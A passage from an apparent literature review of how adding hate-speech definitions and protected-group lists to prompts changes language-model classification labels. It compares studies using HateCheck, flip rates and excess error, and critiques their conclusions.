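Bunovska's study is a small bachelor thesis from Delft University of Technology, completed in June 2026. It uses two models with about three billion parameters each, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Far stronger models exist, so the thesis is more useful as an example of relabelling than as a guide to how well current models follow definitions.

The study uses six definitions and 3,634 texts from the extended HateCheck, excluding the deliberately misspelled ones. Four of the definitions come from Bulgarian law, Croatian law, Meta's policy and Reddit's policy. Bunovska wrote the other two from the Hate Speech Criteria. Those two protect the same groups, but one also lists what it excludes, including gender. Each model labelled every text once without a definition and once with each of the six, and could answer only 1 or 0.

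The flip rate is the share of texts whose label changed when the definition was added. A beneficial flip is a change from wrong to right, and a harmful flip is the reverse. The second column is calculated from the thesis's other figures.

| Definition | Share of texts hateful | Flan-T5: flips | Beneficial | Accuracy change (points) | Qwen: flips | Beneficial | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
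| Bulgarian law | 28% | 358 | 91% | +8.2 | 193 | 84% | +3.7 |
| Croatian law | 63% | 296 | 69% | +3.0 | 247 | 71% | +2.8 |
| Meta | 63% | 256 | 64% | +2.0 | 193 | 38% | −1.3 |
| Reddit | 50% | 325 | 91% | +7.4 | 262 | 71% | +3.0 |
| Own, inclusions only | 39% | 259 | 88% | +5.5 | 188 | 56% | +0.6 |
| Own, with exclusions | 39% | 289 | 91% | +6.5 | 186 | 52% | +0.2 |

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which labels are used to score it. When Flan-T5-XL was given no definition, the same answers were 80% correct by the Croatian labels and 51% correct by the Bulgarian ones. If every text that is hateful under the Bulgarian law is also hateful under the Croatian one, a model that applied the Bulgarian law perfectly would agree with only 65% of the Croatian labels, which is lower than the 80% Flan-T5-XL scored without a definition.

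Relabelling by rule also has weaknesses. Without a definition, each model scores the same to four decimal places under the Croatian and Meta labels, so the two sets of labels must be identical or nearly so. Yet the five components cannot express Meta's weaker protection for immigrants. The rule also counts insults to a group as hateful under both laws, although the quoted laws punish incitement and a court might not treat every insult that way. A model that followed the wording more closely than the rule does would again score lower.

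Spelling out the exclusions had little effect. Bunovska's two definitions have the same reference labels. The one with exclusions raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by only one point more than the one without, and it did slightly worse for Qwen. Bunovska concludes that laws and platform policies generally guide the models better than definitions built from the criteria. The evidence for that general claim is weak, because it comes from two definitions of each kind and two models, without significance tests. Meta's policy also made Qwen less accurate.

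### From flips to accuracy

The Bulgarian law had the largest effect on Flan-T5-XL. Adding it changed 358 of 3,634 labels (9.85%). Of these changes, 91.3% (about 327) corrected a wrong label, and the other 31 or so made a correct label wrong. The net gain of about 296 correct labels raised accuracy from 51% to 59%.

The same calculation works for any test with two labels. Let N be the number of texts, B the number of beneficial flips and H the number of harmful ones. Every flip is one or the other, so the total number of flips is F = B + H. The number of correct labels changes by B − H. If f = F/N is the flip rate and b = B/F is the beneficial share, then

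net accuracy change = (B − H)/N = f × (b − (1 − b)) = f × (2b − 1).

For the Bulgarian law, the formula gives an accuracy gain of 0.0985 × (2 × 0.913 − 1) ≈ 0.081. If half the flips are beneficial, accuracy stays the same however many labels change. The formula does not hold with a third label such as "offensive", because a flip can then go from one wrong label to another.

A model can have a high beneficial share and still mislabel many texts. When the definition was added, Flan-T5-XL's false-positive rate under the Bulgarian law fell from 0.66 (about 1,740 texts) to 0.54 (about 1,420), so the model still flagged more than half of the non-hateful texts. Before the change, roughly two-thirds of the false positives were probably texts that the Croatian law covers and the Bulgarian one does not, such as attacks on women. The rest were non-hateful under both laws.

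The beneficial share also depends on how many errors there were to correct. If a model flipped labels at random, the expected beneficial share would equal its original error rate, which is 49% under the Bulgarian labels and 20% under the Croatian ones. The 91% and 69% in the table are therefore not directly comparable. Casanova and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rescue rate, which is the share of the original errors that were corrected. With Flan-T5-XL, this rate was higher for the Croatian law (about 28%) than for the Bulgarian law (18%).

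Even a beneficial flip does not prove that the model used the group list. Bunovska prints Flan-T5-XL's answers for ten texts about gender, chosen at random from those with at least one beneficial flip. The model labeled one of them, a threat to stab a woman, hateful without a definition and non-hateful with the Bulgarian law. This flip counts as beneficial because that law leaves out gender. But the model also labeled the threat non-hateful with the Croatian law and with Meta's policy, both of which protect women. For this text, the definitions may just have made the model less likely to flag anything. Researchers can check for this by adding the unlisted group to the list and seeing whether the label flips back.

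## Labels with no definition and with a definition added

To measure how a definition changes the labels, researchers need a baseline, usually the same prompt without the definition. This baseline reflects the model's default concept of hate speech, which may be wider or narrower than the researcher's definition.

### The default concept

Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech does the default behaviour of large language models …*, examined the concept of hate speech that two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4, use by default. The models labelled texts as hateful or not without a definition, and also described the texts using the five Hate Speech Criteria. Because the models might have seen the texts in training, Xiong compared the results with those on a set of new cases. Xiong also paraphrased the prompts and added a definition of dominance.

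Both models labelled hateful content accurately and were good at identifying the target group, but they did poorly at judging dominance. They marked almost all hostile speech as "dominating", as if the criterion were about the text's tone rather than the target's social position. A prompt that exempts "attacks on dominant groups" may therefore fail unless it names those groups.

Systems also differ in what they count as hate speech by default. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) with moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral and with Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer. They deliberately gave no definition. They inserted each of 125 group names into the same 7,668 hostile sentences and compared the systems' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

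The average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.42 on OpenAI's moderation service and 0.94 on Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2. Some of this disagreement may come from the scales, since the moderation services return a confidence value while the language models rated severity from 1 to 10. But the systems also disagreed about positive sentences, such as those about "alt-right members", which scored 0.96 on Mistral's moderation service and 0 with GPT-4o.

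The scores also show which groups these default concepts cover. Averaged over all seven systems, hostile sentences scored 0.82 when the target was a sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender. They scored 0.56 for education and ideology, and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Slurs account for part of the gap, because Fasching and Lelkes used them to name some of the groups. Even so, the ranking resembles the usual lists of protected characteristics, though without a sharp boundary. Hostility towards college students scores lower than hostility towards gay people, but above zero.

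Before their main experiment, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences. The prompts differed in length, scale, output format and definition of hate speech. Each language model gave nearly the same answers whichever prompt it received, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Fasching and Lelkes concluded that each model's conception of hate speech stayed stable however they framed the task.

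This is good evidence that default concepts are stable, but weaker evidence that they override a definition. The paper includes only Fasching and Lelkes's final prompt, so we can't tell whether any of the definitions excluded something the models would normally flag. If all of them described hate speech in the usual way, a model that followed them would also have given stable answers.

Safety training may make a model's default concept of hate speech harder to change. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim compared models with strong safety training to "uncensored" models with little. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% versus 64.1%) and more resistant to prompts that assigned them a political persona. They might also resist a definition added to the prompt, although a definition is different from a persona.

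### Three models on three datasets

Melis and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of prompts with and without a definition, using their 14 conceptual elements to word the definitions. They tested three small open models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL (about 3 billion). They took 3,901 texts each from HateCheck, the Dynamic dataset and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), 68% of them hateful. That share matches HateCheck's but is far higher than in the full MHS data.

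In the first step, Melis and colleagues compared 11 prompts. One had no definition, one used the dataset's own definition, and one used the base definition. Another used a shorter version of the base definition that left out the inherent characteristics and so described merely offensive language. The other seven expanded the base definition with longer descriptions of the form, the target or the content. In the second step, they took the best base version for each model and dataset and added a list of protected groups, either alone or with sentences about consequences, exceptions and implicit hate.

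The table shows macro-F1 out of 100, based on three runs of each prompt.

| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best base version | Best base version plus group list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 76.9 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 75.7 |
| Dynamic | Llama-3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
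| Dynamic | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Dynamic | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 63.0 |
| MHS | Llama-3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| MHS | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| MHS | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.0 |

Adding a definition had no consistent effect. HateCheck's own definition lowered Llama-3's score on HateCheck by eight points but raised Flan-T5's by almost four. Flan-T5 did better with every definition than with none, on all three datasets. Mistral did worse with each dataset's own definition than with none. The dataset's own definition was the best of the 11 prompts in only one of the nine pairings of model and dataset, Llama-3 on the Dynamic texts, although Melis and colleagues had expected it to fit the dataset's labels best.

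The effect of a definition's length varied by model. Flan-T5's scores tended to rise with longer definitions, while Mistral's scores on HateCheck fell (a correlation of −0.96 with length). Wording also mattered, even when the content was the same. According to Melis and colleagues, the MHS dataset's definition contains the same conceptual elements as their base definition, but Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the MHS definition and 70.7 with the base definition.

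*Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026) repeated part of this comparison with models of two to three billion parameters. Adding HateCheck's own definition raised Gemma-2's macro-F1 on HateCheck from 75.0 to 82.5. Qwen2.5 stayed at 83.1, and Llama-3.2 went from 80.2 to 80.0. Across the two studies, adding the same definition changed the score on the same benchmark by between −8 and +7.5 points.

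### Which errors a definition changes

The models made different kinds of errors, which helps explain the mixed results. Llama-3 mostly erred by labelling non-hateful text as hateful. HateCheck includes misleading non-hateful cases, such as counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and abuse of individuals. Llama-3 mislabelled 48% of these without a definition and 60% with the best base version of the definition, though it then missed slightly less hate. Mistral more often missed hate, and definitions reduced its false positives. Flan-T5's errors were more balanced, but it missed a lot of hate in the Dynamic texts.

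Melis and colleagues also examined two of the added sentences. One explains that hate speech can be implicit and use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. The other makes an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. The table gives the percentage of HateCheck cases that each model mislabelled. Both prompts with a definition also contain the group list.

| Model | Type of case | No definition | With implicit hate | With exceptions |
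|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | Misleading non-hateful | 47.6 | 67.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3 | Indirectly phrased hate | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3 | Misspelled hate | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Mistral | Misleading non-hateful | 34.8 | 28.4 | 23.3 |
| Mistral | Indirectly phrased hate | 18.8 | 15.7 | 27.1 |
| Mistral | Misspelled hate | 20.8 | 19.8 | 29.2 |

Melis and colleagues conclude that a sentence about a particular type of case reduces the errors on that type. Both models did miss less indirect hate with the sentence about implicit hate, and both flagged fewer misleading cases with the exceptions than with that sentence. But the results on misspelled cases suggest a simpler explanation, that the sentences make the models more or less likely to flag text in general. Neither sentence is about spelling, yet Mistral missed 29% of the misspelled hate with the exceptions and only 20% with the sentence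 about implicit hate.

Adding a sentence about implicit hate to the group list raised Mistral's macro-F1 on HateCheck from 76.9 to 80.7 but lowered Llama-3's from 79.7 to 77.4. This may be because Mistral had been missing hate, while Llama-3 was already flagging too much.

### Contamination and chance

Llama-3 scored best on HateCheck when the prompt had no definition, and Melis and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the benchmark in training. Of the three models, they could rule this out only for Flan-T5. If a model has memorised the labels, its score without a definition is too high, and adding a definition can appear to hurt performance merely because it changes a prompt that already worked.

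Contamination is a plausible cause of the drop, but the score could also have fallen without it. HateCheck's non-hateful cases closely resemble hate, so any prompt that makes a model flag more text as hateful will lower its score on them. Researchers could check whether contamination is the cause by testing the model on newly written cases, as Xiong did. If a definition lowered the score on those too, memorisation could not be the reason.

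Chance also affected the labels, because Melis and colleagues used a temperature of 0.95 for Llama-3 and Flan-T5 and 0.7 for Mistral. Without a definition, Flan-T5 gave the same label in all three runs for only 70% of the HateCheck texts and 58% of the Dynamic texts. With HateCheck's own definition, the figure for HateCheck rose to 75%.

Part of Flan-T5's improvement may therefore come from more consistent answers. If a model labels a text correctly with a probability of 80% and a definition raises this to 90%, the expected number of errors halves, even though the model already favoured the right label without the definition. Consistency cannot explain all of the improvement, because Flan-T5-XL still became more accurate with all six definitions when Bunovska switched off the random sampling.

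### Adding an open group list

The prompts for the last two columns of the macro-F1 table differ only in whether they include the group list. The list contains ten characteristics, from race and religion to social status and health conditions, and ends with "or other characteristics". Adding it lowered macro-F1 in six of the nine cases and raised it in three. The changes ranged from −1.3 points (Mistral on HateCheck) to +0.8 (Llama-3 on the Dynamic texts).

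This list is open, so it excludes nobody, and the base definition already covers anyone attacked for an inherent characteristic. A model that followed both prompts perfectly would give nearly the same labels with either, so these results don't show that group lists hardly matter. On MHS, the change in wording added no new element but moved Llama-3's score more than the list did in any of the nine cases.

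Macro-F1 can also change only slightly when the results for a single group change a lot, as in the earlier example of sentences about disabled people. By a rough calculation, Mistral's loss of 1.3 points on HateCheck corresponds to about 50 more missed sentences. Melis and colleagues do not report results by group, so all 50 could be about the same group.

In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama-3 and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HateCheck texts with seven definitions and fixed labels. Llama-3's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but its false-positive rate ranged from 32% with a definition based on Reddit's policy to 47% with one based on Croatian law, a difference that is hard to see from accuracy alone.

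Llama-3 had the same accuracy, 84%, with two of those definitions. It made 424 false positives and missed 179 hateful texts with a restrictive definition, compared with 544 false positives and 53 missed texts with the Croatian one, so at least 246 of the 3,728 labels differ between the two prompts. Qwen2.5 labeled 752 texts (20%) correctly under some definitions and incorrectly under others.

### Three definitions on Gab posts

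Korre and colleagues tested three definitions on 500 real posts from Gab, a social network. Annotators had labeled half of the posts hateful. The Gab dataset's own definition is moderately detailed, the Macedonian Wikipedia's is very detailed, and the Merriam-Webster dictionary's is very general. The study did not test a prompt without a definition. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Model | Gab dataset | Wikipedia | Dictionary |
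|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The counts that Korre and colleagues print for Llama-3 with the Gab definition give an F1 of 0.70, so the paper may have swapped the two lower figures. Either way, Llama-3 did best with the most detailed definition, and Mistral did worst with it.

Llama-3 labeled 54 posts differently under the Gab and Wikipedia definitions, and 48 posts differently under the dictionary definition and each of the others. With the Wikipedia definition, it flagged more abuse of individuals and more hostile posts about liberals, communists and undocumented migrants. That definition mentions political views, so at least some of the changes were consistent with its wording. Korre and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models rely more on their own knowledge than on the definition. As one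 example, they cite a post about friends getting "infected with communism", which Llama-3 called non-hateful even though the definition mentions political views. This example is weak because the post attacks an ideology and may not be hateful under the Wikipedia definition either.

They also gave Llama-3 definitions from Israeli and Syrian law, apparently with the same 500 posts. The Israeli definition covers race, colour, ethnicity and religion, and the Syrian one only race. If any of the posts attack a religion, a model that followed the lists should flag fewer posts under the Syrian definition. But the two sets of labels agreed on 478 posts, and both definitions scored 0.74. This suggests the model largely ignored the difference. However, the paper also reports an agreement score of 0.75 for this pair, which does not fit the count of 478.

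With Nockleby's broad definition, which has an open list of protected groups, Llama-3's F1 fell to 0.32, and the model seems to have flagged only a few dozen posts. Nothing in the definition's wording explains why the widest list produced the fewest flags.

### Refusals

Some label changes result from refusals rather than classification decisions. Llama-3 sometimes refused to answer because a post was harmful, and Korre and colleagues counted each refusal as "non-hateful". The model refused 1% of the posts with the Wikipedia definition, 1.6% with the Gab definition and 5% with the dictionary definition. Switching from the dictionary to the Wikipedia definition can therefore change some labels only because the model refuses fewer posts.

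Refusals may have a large effect on the scores. Five per cent of 500 posts is 25, and a model is more likely to refuse hateful posts than harmless ones. If all 25 were hateful and Llama-3 had labelled them correctly, its F1 with the dictionary definition would rise by about 0.07, closing most of the gap to its F1 with the Wikipedia definition. Refusals might also explain the odd result for Nockleby's definition, but the paper gives refusal rates only for the three main definitions.

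Other studies handled refusals differently. Mistral refused so often that Melis and colleagues used software that forces an answer in the required format. Bateni retried invalid answers up to four times and excluded any that were still invalid. This removed only one answer, which had a misspelled keyword. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, and they advise caution about its results.

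Forcing an answer produces a complete set of labels but hides how often the model would refuse in normal use. Excluding refusals can distort a comparison, because the labels from the two prompts then cover different texts. It is better to count refusals as a separate outcome and calculate the flip rate only on texts that the model labelled under both prompts.

### Reliance on the default concept or hidden obedience

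These results may mean that models mostly apply their default concept of hate speech, whatever the prompt says. Alternatively, models may follow the definition, but tests with fixed labels cannot show it.

In the experiments of Melis and colleagues, the similarity of the base definitions is enough to explain why the labels changed little. These definitions cover much the same groups and differ mainly in detail, so even a model that followed them exactly would have changed few labels.

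Some of the errors in Dragomir's results are probably cases where the model followed the definition in the prompt, because HateCheck's labels stay the same whichever definition is used. Qwen2.5 missed 469 hateful texts with the Croatian definition and 89 with the one based on Reddit's policy. Dragomir attributes the difference to the model becoming too cautious when given formal legal criteria. But the Croatian law punishes incitement, so a model that applied it literally would leave many of HateCheck's insults unflagged.

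Other results support the first reading. Dragomir's restrictive definition excludes statements that criticise hateful content, and HateCheck also labels such statements non-hateful, so its fixed labels are a fair standard here. With this definition, Llama-3 still flagged 78% of the cases in which someone quotes hate speech to condemn it, compared with 97% with a basic definition, and Qwen2.5 flagged 53%. The remaining errors might also be failures of comprehension, since a model cannot apply an exception for condemnation if it does not recognise that the speaker is condemning something.

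Bunovska's test is the fairest because it used relabelling. In all but one combination of model and definition, most of the label changes were beneficial, which would be unlikely if the models ignored the definitions. But only 5% to 10% of the labels changed. With the Bulgarian law in the prompt, Qwen2.5 still flagged 77% of the texts that are non-hateful under that law, compared with 82% without a definition.

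Both readings are partly right. Testing against fixed labels understates how closely models follow the definition. But even when the labels match the definition, small models make most of their decisions as they would without it. For these models, a definition is better understood as adjusting their default concept of hate speech than as replacing it.

This conclusion may not apply to current models. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, the Mistral model from 2023, and Llama-3, Phi-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 from 2024. Xiong's study includes the newer Gemma 4, but mainly examines its default concept of hate speech. Paschalides and colleagues tested newer models, but combined the definition with explanations of the labels. A more informative test would give a 2026 model the same prompt with no definition, with a broad one and with a narrow one, and score each set of answers against labels derived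 from the definition used.

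## Labels when a group is listed or left out

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran part of such a test. They gave four current Chinese models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) the same prompt with and without HateCheck's definition, and counted the errors for each group separately. The definition lists sex but not immigration status, so the comparison covers one listed group (women) and one that is arguably unlisted (immigrants).

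The texts are 2,947 sentences from the 421 HateCheck templates (325 hateful, 96 non-hateful) that exist for all seven groups. The shorter prompt named the concept "hate_speech" without explaining it, gave the two allowed labels and asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. The longer prompt added a line with the definition. The temperature was 0 for both.

### Excess error

Comparing raw error rates between groups can be misleading, because HateCheck doesn't test every group with the same kinds of sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 13 (10.4%) of the non-hateful sentences about black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But eight of those 13 sentences contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

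Wang and Song therefore use the shared templates to calculate each group's excess error, which is its error rate minus the mean error rate of the other six groups on the same templates. Let e<sub>tg</sub> be 1 if the model mislabels template t when it names group g, and 0 if the label is right. With T templates,

excess error of g = (1/T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> [e<sub>tg</sub> − (1/6) × Σ<sub>h≠g</sub> e<sub>th</sub>]

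The inner sum runs over the other six groups. The formula gives an excess false-negative rate for hateful templates and an excess false-positive rate for non-hateful ones. GLM's excess false-positive rate for black people was 3.6 percentage points, about half the gap in the raw figures.

The template "I really can't stand [IDENTITY] like you" has seven versions, one for each group. If a model misses only the version about women, women score 1 − 0/6 = 1 on this template and each of the other groups scores 0 − 1/6 = −0.17. If the model also misses the version about immigrants, women and immigrants each score 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 and the other five groups each score 0 − 2/6 = −0.33. A group's excess error is the average of its scores over all the templates.

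The seven scores always add up to zero, so excess error measures only how each group compares with the others. A model that missed every hateful sentence would have an excess of zero for every group. The excess for women can also fall just because the model gets worse at recognising hate against another group.

### The same sentence about women

Without a definition in the prompt, all four models had a balanced accuracy between 0.953 and 0.966 on all of HateCheck. Yet changing only the group name changed the label in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

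Most of these templates included a missed sentence about women. Hy4's excess false-negative rate for women was 8.3 points, DeepSeek's was 4.4 and GLM's was 1.6. Hy4 also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants. The 95% interval included zero for every other pairing of group and model.

Hy4 missed 32 hateful sentences about women. Nine had deliberate misspellings, but others were as plain as "Women are just so sickening." It did not flag "I really can't stand women like you." Its explanation was that the sentence expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". It labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful and described a "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group".

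To see how common this contrast was, Wang and Song searched the models' reasons for set phrases. They counted templates where the reason for the missed sentence about women described it as personal or as not targeting a group, while the reason for another group's version mentioned protected status. Hy4 showed the contrast in 22 of 30 templates, DeepSeek in 9 of 16 and GLM in 4 of 6. Wang and Song conclude that these models apply a different concept of hate speech when the target is women.

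The comparison itself produces some of this contrast, because a model that calls a hostile sentence non-hateful has to give some reason, and "it's personal" is an obvious one. The sentences about immigrants that Hy4 missed showed the same contrast in 9 of 15 templates. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the model may have justified its label after the fact. Wang and Song accept that a stated reason may not reveal how the model reached its label.

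Ordinary usage may also explain part of the gap. "That woman" is a normal way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to membership of a group. GLM did not flag "I really am just going to murder that woman." because it treated the sentence as an outburst against an individual, but it flagged the version about a trans person. Some human readers might make the same distinction, although the annotators overwhelmingly agreed with HateCheck's labels. Usage cannot explain why GLM did not flag "Women are just so sickening.", which is about women in general.

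Wang and Song's own counts contradict their statement that Hy4 flagged the same wording for every other group. Hy4's labels varied by group in 34 hateful templates. It missed the sentence about women in 30 of them and the one about immigrants in 15, so it missed both in at least 11. Some of these sentences may have been close to Hy4's threshold for hate speech whichever group they named.

### Adding a definition that lists sex

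The table shows excess false-negative rates in percentage points. The changes can differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.

| Model | Group | No definition | With definition | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | Women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −1.5 (−3.7 to +0.5) |
| DeepSeek | Women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −1.8 (−4.1 to +0.5) |
| GLM | Women | 1.6 | 1.5 | Not reported |
| Hy4 | Immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +3.8 (+1.8 to +6.1) |

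The two larger falls for women were not statistically significant, but the rise for immigrants was. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had flagged without it, on the grounds that "immigrants are not listed among the protected groups in the provided definition".

Wang and Song infer that models strictly follow a list when it leaves a group out but tend not to follow it when it includes one. Their results are too limited to support this, and in some respects suggest the opposite.

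The evidence on omissions comes from one model, Hy4, which did not apply the list strictly. It flagged more than 90% of the 325 hostile sentences about immigrants, although it would have labelled all of them non-hateful if it had treated the list as complete and immigrants as unlisted. Similarly, the small models in Bunovska's thesis still flagged most of the texts that the Bulgarian law leaves out.

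When a group is listed, a change that is not statistically significant may still be real. Hy4's interval is compatible with the definition removing almost half of its excess error for women, and also with a slight increase. DeepSeek missed the sentence about women in 16 templates without the definition and in 9 with it. Hy4's misses fell only from 30 to 27, and part of the drop in its excess error for women comes from its 13 new misses for immigrants. These raise the average error of the other six groups by 13/(6 × 325), which lowers the excess for women by 0.7 points.

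A fairer comparison uses the share of labels that changed among those that should have changed. Without the definition, Hy4 flagged about 310 hostile sentences about immigrants. If the definition excludes immigrants, all of these labels should have changed, but only 13 (4%) did. Among the missed sentences about women, the net improvement was 3 of 30 (10%) for Hy4 and 7 of 16 (44%) for DeepSeek. These results give no sign that leaving a group out has a stronger effect than listing it. They do not prove the opposite either, because the numbers are small and some errors would probably disappear after any change to the prompt.

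Besides listing protected groups, the extra line requires that abuse of individuals target them "for being a part of that group". With the definition in the prompt, DeepSeek did not flag the threat to murder "that woman", because the threat "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". Listing sex may have made the models more likely to flag sentences about women, while this targeting condition may have made them less likely to. The experiment added both at once, so it cannot separate the two effects.

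### Does "national origin" cover immigrants?

Hy4's new misses count as errors because HateCheck labels hostile sentences about immigrants as hateful. Röttger and colleagues chose immigrants to represent "national origin", one of the characteristics in their definition. On their reading, the list covers immigrants, and Hy4 failed to apply it to them.

This reading has some merit, because immigrants come from another country and hostility towards them is often hostility towards foreigners. But the word "immigrant" doesn't specify a country of origin. A woman born in France to Moroccan parents may share their national origin, as discrimination law uses the term, yet only her parents are immigrants. Meta, YouTube and Reddit all list immigration status in addition to nationality or national origin, which would be unnecessary if one plainly covered the other. HateCheck's wording doesn't resolve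 the question, so Hy4's reading is defensible.

The 13 changed labels are harmful flips if the definition covers immigrants and beneficial flips if it does not. Hy4 applied neither reading consistently, because it changed these labels but still flagged nearly 300 sentences about immigrants, which would be false positives under the second reading.

### Errors that all four models share

The models' default concepts of hate speech also differ from HateCheck's labels on abuse that has no protected target. Without a definition in the prompt, all four models mislabelled the same 26 cases in the full suite. Wang and Song estimate that there would have been about 2.7 such cases if each model had made its errors independently within each functional test.

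Twenty-four of the 26 are abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck does not protect. For example, all four models flagged "You are human garbage." and "She should be killed.", both of which HateCheck labels non-hateful. The prompt did not say that the abuse had to target a protected group, so these cases show that the models' default concepts are broader than HateCheck's definition, not that the models failed to follow instructions.

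It is not known whether the definition would have corrected these labels, because Wang and Song tested it only on the shared templates, and most of the 24 sentences name no group. Dragomir's results for an older model are discouraging. Llama-3 correctly labelled only 15% to 45% of HateCheck's cases of abuse against individuals, depending on which of seven definitions it received.

The shared errors also cast doubt on the models' explanations for not flagging hateful sentences about women. GLM labeled the threat to murder "that woman" non-hateful, with the explanation that it targeted an individual, but flagged "She should be killed.", which also targets an individual. If GLM had applied a rule about individuals, it would have flagged neither sentence.

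### Western models

Wang and Song tested only models from Chinese developers, on short English sentences written for a benchmark. Other models also detect hate against women less well. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) compared the scores five classifiers gave to 333 HateCheck templates, each filled in turn with all seven groups. Every classifier tended to score the sentences about women and disabled people lower than the same sentences about other groups.

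Jin and colleagues also tested more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, detected 99% of the hate against gay people and Muslims in these sentences, but 83% of the hate against women and 79% of the hate against immigrants. The sentences differ from group to group, so their wording may explain some of the gap. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven mostly Western systems on identical sentences, and these systems also gave lower average scores to hostility towards migration groups (0.69) than towards gender groups (0.77).

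Gaps between groups are not inevitable. In December 2020, Röttger and colleagues found that Google's Perspective API labelled about 80% of the template cases correctly for each of the seven groups. The classifier that did worst on women had the same architecture as another that did worst on disabled people (37% correct), so the difference probably came from the training data.

### Editing the list

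The closest existing experiment on how the list of protected groups affects labels comes from a company testing its own product. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built a system that looks up relevant passages of a written hate speech policy and gives them to a model derived from Llama 3.3. They filled HateCheck's templates with three new groups: Trump voters, homeless people and furries, who are fans of animal characters with human traits. They added all three to the policy's list, then removed one at a time and relabelled attacks on that group as non-hateful.

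The system followed these edits almost completely. It flagged 333 of the 354 hateful sentences about Trump voters when the list included them and at most 13 when it did not. The results for the other two groups were similar.

The system's labels followed the policy far more closely than Hy4's did. One likely reason is that hostility towards Trump voters or furries is not central to most default concepts of hate speech, so the policy had a weaker default to override. The system was also instructed to judge each text against the policy. Removing a group's name from a detailed policy may work well for groups like these and poorly for women or Muslims, whose removal Willats and colleagues did not test.

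The edits also affected groups they did not target. Removing furries from the list lowered the detection rate for hate against Trump voters from 94% to 86%, and removing homeless people lowered it to 85%. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping terms in the policy caused these drops.

Deleting a rule has much less effect on other models. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave small models a list of safety rules, then deleted only the rule that a text broke, which made the text permissible. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" for 64% of the texts, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply rules supplied by the user, did so for only 36%. The rules covered many kinds of content, not just hate speech, but the result contradicts any general claim that models stop flagging content when the rule against it is removed.

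Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, offer weak evidence of an asymmetry between loosening and tightening a policy. They gave two small models a loose hate speech policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation, and a strict one, which removed anything offensive. The loose policy reversed 51% of Llama-3.1's earlier decisions to remove a post and 73% of Mistral's. The strict policy reversed 48% of Llama-3.1's earlier decisions to allow a post and 58% of Mistral's. However, they seem to have counted every removed post as a conflict with the loose policy, including dehumanising posts that it would still remove, so some of the unreversed decisions were correct. Both policies also changed the kind of expression covered, not which groups were protected.

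### A test that isolates the list

To measure the effect of the list alone, a researcher has to keep the rest of the definition fixed and change the status of one group at a time. The table gives five versions of a list and the correct labels for "[IDENTITY] are disgusting." under each. In all five, the rest of the definition describes hate speech as abuse of a protected group or its members.

| Version | Protected characteristics | Immigrants | Women | Artists |
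|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | Race, religion, sex, disability, immigration status; no others | Hateful | Hateful | Non-hateful |
| One removed | Race, religion, sex, disability; no others | Non-hateful | Hateful | Non-hateful |
| One added | Race, religion, sex, disability, immigration status, occupation; no others | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Reordered | Immigration status, disability, sex, religion, race; no others | Hateful | Hateful | Non-hateful |
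| One removed, open ending | Race, religion, sex, disability or similar characteristics | Decide in advance | Hateful | Decide in advance |

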